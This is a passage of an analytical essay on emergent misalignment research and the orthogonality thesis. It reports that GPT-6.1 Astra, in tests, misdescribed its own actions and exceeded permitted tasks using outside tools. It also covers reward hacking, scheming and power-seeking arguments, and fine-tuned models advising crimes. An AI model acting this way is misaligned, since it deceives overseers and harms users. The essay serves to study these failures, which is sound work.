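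This looks more like an adjustable motive than anything researchers found in the game-playing networks, although the operator can still select only traits the model has already learned. Li and colleagues report that Runjin Chen and colleagues saw broad shifts along these vectors after fine-tuning models on narrow tasks, an early sign that motives can shift by accident.

### Emergent misalignment

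The best-known example of such a shift is what Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. In 2025 they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated eradicating humanity. Comparable training without the flaws did not have this effect.

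In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and they fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind. They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

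Training on wrong answers in each field made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. When correct and wrong data were mixed, misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health advice or about 75% of the code was wrong.

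The broad misalignment does not depend on damage to the model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment, all from a few narrow kinds of answer. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training.

The effect also appeared when the model never saw an example of a bad answer. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, rewarding wrong answers more than correct ones. A reward carries far less information about how to misbehave than thousands of written examples. Wang and colleagues infer that the model probably already represented something like general misconduct, which the reward strengthened. The model's chain of thought sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

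### The toxic persona inside GPT-4o

To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, 2.1 million in this case. Each feature is active on only a small part of text, so researchers can often work out what it represents by reading the passages that activate it most. They selected the 1,000 features that had become most active after training on bad advice, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

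The strongest feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. When the researchers added this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the misaligned copies made them less misaligned. Many of the other features related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. Steering could also damage the model's ability to answer sensibly, so the researchers limited its strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.

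Wang and colleagues propose that pre-training teaches the model many characters, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars strengthens a bad character because this helps the model predict the advice. That character is also associated with robbing banks and despising humanity, so those tendencies would become stronger too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

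The misalignment in GPT-4o was easy to reverse. After further training on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of the answers in the test were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. So retraining on health advice removed most of the broad shift in motives but left part of the habit that had caused it, writing insecure code.

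The speed of such reversals may depend on superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and further risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. They studied only one model, so the result doesn't refute the GPT-4o experiment, but it is a reason not to treat 120 examples as a general figure.

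### Reward hacking and permission

Developers rarely train a model on bad advice deliberately, but they often reward shortcuts by accident. For example, a model that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests, which is a form of reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in realistic training could produce emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues had found a narrower effect. Their model that learned to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature was more active. The results may differ partly because Wang and colleagues' main test counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers.

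*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a later set of training runs with the same pattern. Misalignment rose clearly at about the point where a model began to hack its reward, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. The researchers then used inoculation prompting, which means stating in the training prompts that the hacking is acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never hacked.

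The skill was much the same with or without permission, so it cannot explain the change in motives. That change seems to depend on what the conduct implies about the character performing it. Finding a way round the tests isn't dishonest if someone has been asked to do it, so a bad character no longer helps the model predict or produce the rewarded behaviour.

But inoculation may also work by tying the harmful behaviour to the prompt. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that inoculation separates the triggers for harmful behaviour from the situations the model normally encounters. If so, the behaviour could return in a context that resembled training. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some treatments do hide misalignment in this way, so that a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when given the right cue.

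The main experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* tried to give the model a lasting belief, instead of a prompt, by training it on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The model then expressed this belief when asked, maintained it in debate and under adversarial prompting, and described its own hacking more favourably. It still became misaligned after it learned to hack. Training can therefore change what a model says about its conduct without preventing this shift in its motives.

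### Damage, a change of character or shared machinery?

General damage from training does not explain emergent misalignment well, because a model that had simply broken down would be unlikely to give fluent, consistently malicious advice. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers remained coherent. In some cases, Turner and colleagues made only a very restricted change to a single weight matrix.

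The experiments with the best controls support the same conclusion. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they trained a second copy on the same prompts with good answers. They then tested the models for eight kinds of misconduct with 3,202 questions, leaving out any on the same subject as the training data. The copies trained on good answers showed almost no increase in misconduct, so fine-tuning by itself was not the cause. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between models are unreliable.

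Damage may still explain some of the weaker effects. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, the model became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned after five to ten steps. Domingues and colleagues note that a general loss of ability can show up as misalignment on the usual tests. The LIMO32B result suggests that damage is the main problem in alignment training.

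A change of character fits the evidence better, but it can't be a complete switch to a single evil persona. Li and colleagues tested this by using the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how similar 822 prompts were to the training data. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for "evilness". Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and data. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which makes the pattern look less noisy than it would for single prompts.

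Models that Li and colleagues simply instructed to be evil did not show this pattern consistently. Across four models, the correlation averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. Changing only the format of the content, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data and fundamentally different from a change of persona.

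That conclusion goes a little too far. A person can be cruel at work and kind at home, and a model could likewise take on a bad character mainly in contexts that resemble its training. Distance from the training data would then predict where the character appears, and the persona features would explain why a model trained on car repairs recommends robbing a bank. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly, which is compatible with either account.

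There also seems to be more than one bad character. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Li and colleagues compared the directions associated with misalignment inside the models, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The directions for medical and financial advice scored 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04.

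Li and colleagues then removed these directions from a model trained on bad medical advice. Before this, 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. A single control for "misalignment" may therefore fail, or make the problem worse, if developers misjudge what caused it.

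The remaining possibility is that the same parts of the model produce both the habit and the motive, so neither can change alone. Some evidence supports this. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules to see whether a model could learn a narrow harmful task just as well while becoming less misaligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. The changes in activations on training prompts also overlapped considerably with the changes on unrelated questions. Li and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment.

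But this seems to be a tendency of training, which finds the broad solution first, rather than a limit on what the model can do. GPT-4o kept part of its coding habit after it lost its broader misalignment, and the inoculated models learned to hack without much change in their motives. Overlap in activations is also weak evidence of shared components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that two models may have similar directions without using the same components, and that even overlapping components may have different functions.

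The experiments on emergent misalignment mostly show a shift between patterns of behaviour that the model had already learned. Such a shift needs little data because fine-tuning only has to strengthen an existing pattern, so a motive that rarely appears in the training text might be much harder to instil. Most of these experiments also used short fine-tuning runs. Long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks builds new abilities while rewarding certain behaviour, and could tie the two together more closely. In Huang and colleagues' table, reasoning training improved accuracy by 23 points but also raised the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

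### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of this problem in a much more capable system. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and alignment. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately describe what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user, sometimes by using outside tools or services.

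The model had meanwhile become better at complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had also improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. For example, an agent that can't open a file should try another program, but if the owner has restricted access, it should stop and ask. Training that rewards only finished work would encourage it to persist in both cases.

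The case shows that a model's conduct can get worse from one version to the next while its abilities improve. It doesn't show that training for persistence caused the deception. The press accounts give no test scores, and OpenAI still has to investigate the cause. Persistence is also partly a motive, so the conflict may be more between two motives than between a motive and an ability.

OpenAI will nevertheless use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company evidently expects that a better-behaved system can use the base model's knowledge. That is a commercial judgement about a very expensive asset, and no results yet confirm it. Reusing the base model also falls short of full run-time orthogonality, because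 OpenAI will have to repeat some of the training that made GPT-6.1 Astra good at complex tasks. The new version may again learn to exceed its permissions as it learns to finish its work.

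## What remains of the orthogonality thesis if goals and abilities are learned together?

OpenAI hopes to keep the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra and give it better motives, so its plan depends on whether people can change one existing system. The orthogonality thesis is much broader and also covers systems nobody will ever build. But people use the name for at least four claims, and the entanglement of goals and abilities is a problem for only some of them.

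### Four claims with one name

The orthogonality thesis was originally a claim about what is possible. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, wrote that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed for a few weak constraints. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He added that giving a superintelligence a particular goal could be very difficult in practice.

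In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis in three steps. He argued that superintelligent agents with "essentially arbitrary goals" can exist in our universe, that if people could build human-level AI, they could give it an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence people could build directly or indirectly.

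Entanglement doesn't contradict Bostrom's claim, because a pebble collector could be very capable even if nobody could redirect it. To refute the claim, a critic would have to name a goal that no highly capable system could have. Entanglement is more likely to undermine Armstrong's later steps, because they concern what people can build. If training for some goals never produced much ability, people would have fewer goals to choose from than he thought.

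A stronger claim is that strange goals cause no extra difficulty. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, asks readers to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People could work out how to make lots of paperclips without special trouble, and would still remember to eat, do research and plan ahead. Yudkowsky infers that an agent could do all this equally well if it wanted paperclips for their own sake. In his strong form of the thesis, such an agent involves "no extra difficulty or complication" beyond the difficulty of achieving the goal itself. That exception is needed because some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

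Entanglement weakens this claim. Yudkowsky accepts that some designs restrict an agent's goals, because the thesis needs only one workable design for each goal. But he accepts that the strong form would be false if agents found it especially hard to keep pursuing paperclips or to build successors that would. In the comments, he suggested counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95% as efficient a thinker as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was far too high even if the threshold were lowered to 50%.

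Some people take the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so that

P(goal | level of intelligence) = P(goal).

Suppose 30 out of 100 weak systems want people to flourish. If goals are independent of capability, about 30 out of 100 highly capable systems would want this too. If the number were 60, independence would be false, but the other 40 systems would still show that high intelligence can go with other goals. Entanglement refutes independence if some goals make it easier for a system to become capable, because those goals will then be more common among capable systems.

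Bostrom's argument didn't rely on intelligence and goals being independent. He thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values, and he expected people to be able to predict some of a superintelligence's motives from who designed it or whose brain it was copied from. The founding papers can be read as claiming independence because Bostrom described intelligence and goals as axes along which agents can "freely vary", and Armstrong summarised the idea as the two being "independent of each other".

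The remaining claim is run-time orthogonality, which would let people switch a finished system's goal. *Orthogonality is expensive* describes the clean separation of an AI's goals from its "core intelligence" as a common assumption. Entanglement is the opposite of run-time orthogonality, so the claim is false for every system in which goals and abilities are entangled.

### Carlsmith's goal slot

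Much discussion of AI risk assumes that goals and abilities are separate. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes a mind with a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine". The engine contains the world model, the ability to plan and every other skill, and the slot contains the goal. If a mind is built like this, training could redirect the whole engine at once by changing the goal in the slot. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. In a mind with messy goal-directedness, behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and it is hard to tell which of these are goals and which are skills or beliefs.

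Carlsmith suspects that humans rely partly on something like a reusable planning engine and partly on habits. A person can plan a task she has never done before, but she may also take a cookie just because she walked past the jar. A bond trader relies on instincts that would fail in another market. He expects even quite advanced AI systems to remain a somewhat messy mix of the two, because habits are often faster than explicit planning.

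In a messy mind, values can affect performance. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit men who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work. On the goal-slot picture, they should perform equally well because both have a reason to do the job well. Carlsmith expects Fred to be better at it, because Bob would handle the animals more gently and be distracted by horror and pity. This effect has limits, since spies can work effectively for governments they despise.

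The example is relevant to schemers, AI systems that behave well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. If a system's goals are stored separately from its abilities, a tiny adjustment could turn a harmless system into a schemer that performs just as well as before. If the two are entangled, training would also have to change many habits, and the resulting schemer might be worse at its tasks. Entanglement could therefore make accidental scheming less likely, but it could also make bad goals harder to correct.

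Learning goals and abilities together doesn't make a system safe. People have messy motives, and some seek power very effectively. Emergent misalignment also shows that a little training can shift a language model's motives.

### Can a narrow goal produce general intelligence?

In *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, Showell asks which goals developers could realistically give a generally intelligent system. Showell answers that narrow goals have not worked so far. Protein-folding systems only fold proteins, and chess engines only play chess. Language prediction has produced broader abilities than most objectives, but these are uneven. Showell treats each failure as evidence, usually weak, that a narrow training signal contains too little information to produce general abilities, but allows that an enormous amount of computing power might change the result.

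The evidence is weak partly because chess engines have a narrow world as well as a narrow goal. They receive information only about chess, so no reward could teach them about anything else. A fairer test would give an agent, like the pebble collector, a narrow reward in a rich environment. Silver and colleagues suggested that such an agent might become generally intelligent, and that many different rewards might lead to similar abilities. If they are right, Showell's conclusion is wrong, but nobody has run this test at anywhere near the necessary scale.

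Language models also fit Showell's argument poorly, because their objective, predicting the next word, is very simple, and most of their breadth comes from the text. Showell's remark that language models are poor at understanding images is now out of date, but developers improved them largely by training them on images. That fits better with the view that general abilities need broad experience than with the view that they need a broad goal.

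A system's training objective can also differ from its final goal. A company that wanted a paperclip maximiser could train a model on text to give it general knowledge, then fine-tune it towards paperclips, instead of rewarding an untrained network for paperclips. This may not work for every goal, since the fine-tuning experiments mostly strengthened motives that were already common in human writing. But Showell's examples concern training for a narrow goal from the start, so they are little evidence against training in two stages.

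Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* defends the orthogonality thesis with different examples. Reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward, as long as the reward isn't too rare. Some game-playing programs have become very good at collecting points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game properly. Skill at earning reward therefore doesn't depend on the reward being sensible.

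These programs have narrow skills, so they can't show that a silly reward could produce broad skills. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could train a system to solve complex problems in the real world. He notes that if only some rewards could, complex abilities would indirectly limit the system's goals. The argument also assumes that the reward function determines the system's goal, meaning a pattern in its behaviour. That is doubtful when several goals earn the same reward, as the dock and the lamp did in the corridor.

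### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

A system's goals might also change as it becomes more intelligent, even if nobody tries to change them. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor rejects both Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, which she calls diagonality, that all final goals converge as intelligence increases. She thinks intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents want the same thing, and that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed.

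Taylor's clearest argument concerns ontology, an agent's theory of what exists. Suppose an agent wants to protect fish and counts whales as fish, then learns enough biology to see that its category was a mistake. It could keep protecting whales, drop them or protect all sea animals, and the original goal doesn't determine which. She expects better physics to cause similar trouble for more basic concepts, and she knows of no satisfactory way to translate old goals into a new theory.

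Intelligence and goals can also share concepts. Taylor takes the strong form to imply that

length of the agent's program ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant.

If a goal and the intelligence share material, the program needs to contain it only once. Suppose the intelligence takes 1,000 pages of code and each of two goals takes 20. If 15 pages of the first goal describe concepts that the intelligence already uses, and the second goal shares nothing, an agent with the first goal takes 1,005 pages and an agent with the second takes 1,020. Both agents are possible, but the one with the shorter program is more likely if, as is commonly assumed, simpler programs are more likely to arise.

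The thought experiment about the aliens suggests a reply to Taylor's point. Anyone who could make paperclips for pay already has the concept of a paperclip, so wanting them for their own sake adds very little. A sufficiently knowledgeable agent would have the concepts for almost every achievable goal, and the difference between 1,005 and 1,020 pages would nearly vanish. The robot that ignored the colour of the boxes couldn't have sorted them for pay either, so it isn't a counterexample. Taylor's point therefore matters most for systems with limited knowledge, and for goals whose concepts don't hold up on closer inspection.

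Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. A standard model of choice assumes that an agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

the sum over all w of P(w) × U(a, w),

where P(w) is the probability it gives to each possible state of the world w, and U(a, w) is how much it values the result of the action in that state. If we double the probability of some states, rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and halve the utilities in the doubled states, the total for every action changes by the same factor. The agent makes the same choices as before.

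For example, suppose a delivery robot assigns a probability of ⅓ to rain. Taking a rain cover is worth 6 if it rains and 3 if it stays dry, while leaving it behind is worth 0 if it rains and 5 if it stays dry. Taking the cover has an expected utility of 6 × ⅓ + 3 × ⅔ = 4, compared with about 3.3 for leaving it. A second robot assigns a probability of ½ to rain but values each rainy outcome half as much. Its expected utilities are 3 for taking the cover and 2.5 for leaving it, so it takes the cover too. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell whether the robots differ in their beliefs and values.

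Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, we shouldn't expect values to be independent of intelligence. She rightly considers this argument weaker than some of her others. It shows that behaviour can fit several combinations of belief and value, but the two robots could still store their forecasts and preferences separately. Richens and colleagues avoided this ambiguity because the observer in their procedure supplied the agent's goals.

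Taylor's evidence from people is more direct. Reflecting on ethics can change how people act as well as what they say they value, and people who think hard about a moral question often revise their values to make them more consistent. Taylor admits that she can't measure how strongly intelligence and values are connected. She guesses that they are only three degrees apart, which would make them almost diagonal, but says it is unclear what this number measures.

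Wei Dai commented on the essay that alignment is as important as ever unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values. Taylor doesn't claim that they will, or that they will be morally good. Her arguments count against independence and cast doubt on the strong form. They also suggest that a system could drift from the goal its developers gave it even if they had found and filled the goal slot correctly. She thinks the arguments might rule out some combinations of intelligence and goals, but they don't show that a highly intelligent agent must have good goals.

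### Do beliefs exist to serve goals?

In 2026 critics of the thesis began to argue from selection, which includes both natural evolution and the training of neural networks. One argument distinguishes reproduction, which evolution selects for, from animals' internal goals, such as finding food. An animal can represent a goal only in terms of its own world model, so a worm with 302 neurons can have the goal of avoiding heat but not of getting a job. Selection shapes the world model and the internal goals together, since both are useful only if they help the animal do what selection favours. On this view, an agent has its beliefs because they serve its goals.

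The worm is consistent with Bostrom's thesis, because he had already said that simple systems might be unable to have complex motives. A further part of the argument is that every agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so some goals must be too complicated for any agent to represent. But this rules out only extremely complicated goals, not simple ones like making paperclips. The claim that selection shapes beliefs and goals together is more important, because it gives a general reason to expect the two to be entangled in trained systems.

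Supporters of this argument find it encouraging for alignment because it narrows the range of likely AI systems to those that evolution or reinforcement learning could produce. That is encouraging only if most of the remaining systems have good goals. Evolution is not a reassuring precedent, because the goals it gave people once served reproduction but now often work against it, as when people use birth control.

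*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that it would lose a long competition to systems that value intelligence and keeping their options open. The maximiser would have to keep restating its goal in the terms of each better theory of physics, and resist any improvement to itself that might change that goal.

Yudkowsky answers on Arbital that a paperclip maximiser can do science and gather resources because these lead to more paperclips, so it is at almost no disadvantage compared with an agent that loves science. The essay replies that this explains how such an agent could behave sensibly, but not whether its goal would survive a long period of competition and self-modification. The distinction is fair, but the prediction that the goal would not survive depends on the competition lasting. If a paperclip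 maximiser gained a decisive lead early, it could stop its rivals from catching up. The essay calls this possibility the crux and argues that even then the winner would need to keep getting smarter to stay in control.

### Heylighen on values and relevance

Heylighen (2026) concludes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. In his account, living things have values because they must constantly act to keep themselves alive. Natural selection gave them many separate guides, such as taste, pain and fear, which steer them away from danger before it kills them. A language model doesn't have to keep itself running, so Heylighen thinks it has no drives of its own. It does absorb human values along with human knowledge from its training text, and this helps it focus on what is relevant.

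He argues that an intelligence without such values would run into the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding which possible consequences to consider. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a kitchen can combine in more than a billion ways, and a real kitchen contains far more than thirty. No computer could check a plan against every possibility, so a system needs some sense of what matters before it starts to calculate.

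This is a good objection to a planner that tries to calculate everything, but not to every planner with a strange goal. People who made paperclips for the aliens would rely on their ordinary sense of what is relevant, checking the price of wire and ignoring the colour of the factory door. A machine could learn the same sense of relevance from human writing without sharing the writers' values.

Heylighen is more convincing about where a language model's values come from. A model that learns what is relevant from human text will probably also pick up dispositions to behave as people do. But that text contains cruelty as well as kindness, and developers have accidentally brought out malicious characters in models. Learning from human text therefore makes some values more likely but doesn't guarantee good ones.

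Heylighen also claims that the frame problem rules out instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources and information. This seems too strong, because an agent can notice that money would help without calculating the best plan. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes exceeded its permissions, although evolution had given it no drive to survive or dominate. The tests show that a system can do this when it is useful without desiring power, and they aren't evidence that Astra has a hidden desire for it.

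### Intelligence and moral motives

The philosopher Peter Railton, whose argument Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may have a common root. It might then be hard to remove moral sensitivity from a generally intelligent system without seriously damaging its other abilities, and this form of entanglement would be very good news. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. He claims only that superintelligent systems might turn out to be moral by default, not that they all must be.

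Dung replies that understanding morality is different from being motivated by it. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics even if its only final goal were to make paperclips. Nothing it learned about ethics would give it a reason to stop, because changing its goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips. He concludes that critics would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

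This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks a system will reason its way to better goals. It is less effective against Railton, who is interested in how systems learn. If the only practical way to learn to understand people involved caring about them, moral motives would come with the ability. The experiments on emergent misalignment are some evidence against this, because models could become broadly misaligned and still give coherent answers. Coherence is a low standard, and the models may have lost some ability in subtler ways, but the experiments showed no sign of the serious damage that Railton's view would lead us to expect.

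Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to using the orthogonality thesis to argue for catastrophic risk. They reconstruct the argument with two premises: that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals, while the second requires instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

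Dung accepts that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goals, but denies that it would want to change them. A planner that wants paperclips can see that it would make fewer of them if its values changed. It is also unclear why an AI would need more than instrumental intelligence to escape human control. A system much better than people at predicting, planning and persuading could defeat them even if it never questioned its goals. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

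Dung considers another argument linking intelligence to morality, which comes from Olle Häggström and draws on metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. A superintelligence would then be motivated to act morally. The first and third assumptions are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% towards a necessary link between moral judgement and motivation.

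Dung answers that this link is a condition on what counts as a sincere moral judgement. People who accept it usually say that an expert on ethics who feels no pull towards acting well isn't making real moral judgements. They would say the same of a machine that stated "killing is wrong" and then killed everyone. Their theory affects only how we should describe what the machine believed, and doesn't predict that it would refrain from killing.

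### The argument for risk, premise by premise

The argument for risk from misaligned AI can avoid Müller and Cannon's ambiguity if it uses "capable" throughout to mean good at planning and achieving goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, separates several of its parts, including orthogonality, the difficulty of alignment and the usefulness of power. With the remaining steps filled in, the argument looks like this:

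| Premise | Form of orthogonality needed | Effect of entanglement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers will build highly capable AI agents. | None | May make narrow agents more common than general ones |
| 2. Such an agent could have goals that conflict with human welfare. | Possibility | None |
| 3. High capability doesn't make good goals so likely that people can rely on them. | A much weaker claim than statistical independence | Depends on which goals training favours |
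| 4. Developers can't be sure before release that an agent has the goals they intended. | None | Could help or hurt |
| 5. Most of the goals such an agent might have would give it a reason to seek power. | None, but it assumes a wide spread of goals | Could strengthen or weaken the premise |
| 6. An agent with bad goals could be capable enough to gain power against opposition. | Something close to Yudkowsky's strong form | Weakens the premise if bad goals reduce capability |
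| 7. People could not correct the agent's goals in time. | None, and run-time orthogonality would count against it | Strengthens the premise |

If all seven premises hold, building such agents carries a risk of catastrophe.

Premise 3 often causes confusion because people defend it with arguments for premise 2. Showing that a capable system could have bad goals doesn't show how often capable systems will have them. But premise 3 doesn't require goals to be independent of capability. Even if 90% of highly capable systems had good goals, the other 10% would not, and one of those could be enough to cause a disaster. Anyone who rejects the premise has to show that the connection between capability and good goals is very reliable. None of the critics above has shown this, and most don't claim to.

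Premise 5 depends more on how likely each goal is than people usually notice. Tarsney represents our ignorance of an agent's final goals by treating them as randomly generated, with every outcome equally likely to be the favourite. Suppose an agent can either keep outcomes A and B both available or settle for a third outcome, C. If its favourite is equally likely to be any of the three, it will keep its options open two times out of three. But if training makes C the favourite 60% of the time, it will do so only 40% of the time. Training could instead make A or B more likely, which would strengthen the case for expecting the agent to keep its options open.

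Tarsney sees some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may be of limited use for predicting an agent's behaviour unless we know something about its goals. He is also unsure how much weight to give the argument for AI risk as a whole, partly because alignment might not be hard. When goals and abilities are learned together, the objective that shaped an agent's abilities is also evidence about its goals, so knowledge of the training process becomes more useful both for predicting behaviour and for weighing the argument for risk.

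Premise 6 doesn't require the strong form to be exactly true. A system with bad goals that was 95% as efficient as its rivals could still be extremely dangerous, particularly if it had more computing power. If bad goals halved its efficiency, it would be much easier for other systems to contain. Carlsmith's example of the two farm workers suggests that mismatched values can reduce performance, but nobody has measured the effect in AI systems.

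The argument for risk from misaligned AI doesn't need run-time orthogonality, though people on both sides might expect it to support the case for risk. If it held, people who discovered a bad goal could replace it and keep the system, but a thief could also turn a good system to a bad purpose. Critics who show that goals and abilities are entangled in real networks therefore haven't refuted the argument, and they may have strengthened premise 7.

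### An agent trained on long strategy games

Entanglement can favour some goals over others without favouring good ones. Suppose developers train an agent on thousands of long strategy games in which it builds an economy, scouts the map and fights its rivals. They reward it only for winning. The reward comes too late to guide most of its moves, so its value function learns to give high values to situations that tend to lead to a win. In these situations, the agent has plenty of resources and territory and its rivals have few options. The same training teaches the agent to plan far ahead, hide its intentions and exploit weaknesses.

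Suppose these skills are so entangled with the preference for control that nobody can remove the preference without damaging the agent's ability to plan. Its owner puts it in charge of buying supplies for a company, where there is no final victory to aim for. The agent still judges each situation by how much it controls and how few options others have. It would be good at building up stocks and weakening a competitor, but bad at leaving suppliers free to make their own choices, because it treats other people's options as a threat whenever it plans.

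In this example, entanglement has narrowed the range of goals, as critics of the orthogonality thesis expect, and might even make it impossible to turn the agent into a paperclip maximiser. But the remaining goals are dangerous. The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* reaches a similar conclusion about competition in general. It predicts that the winners will value intelligence and options, but does not claim that they will be compatible with human life.

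The result depends on the training. If the agent had instead learned from long cooperative games that it won only when its partners achieved their own aims, its skills might be tied to an interest in other people's success. Real game-playing systems are also much more limited than this imaginary one. Carlsmith describes AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, as plausibly goal-directed to some extent but brittle. AlphaStar is therefore not evidence that such an agent would seek power in a company.

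Christiano worried that training might favour the wrong goals. According to Arbital, he gave some significant probability to the idea that only certain goals can remain stable in a powerful AI system that reflects on and retrains itself. These might be goals about the system's own sensory data, because they are easier to check during retraining than goals about the world. In the comments, he wrote that if orthogonality did fail, "human values" seemed much more likely to be ruled out than paperclips.

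## What follows for proposals to keep AI systems under human direction?

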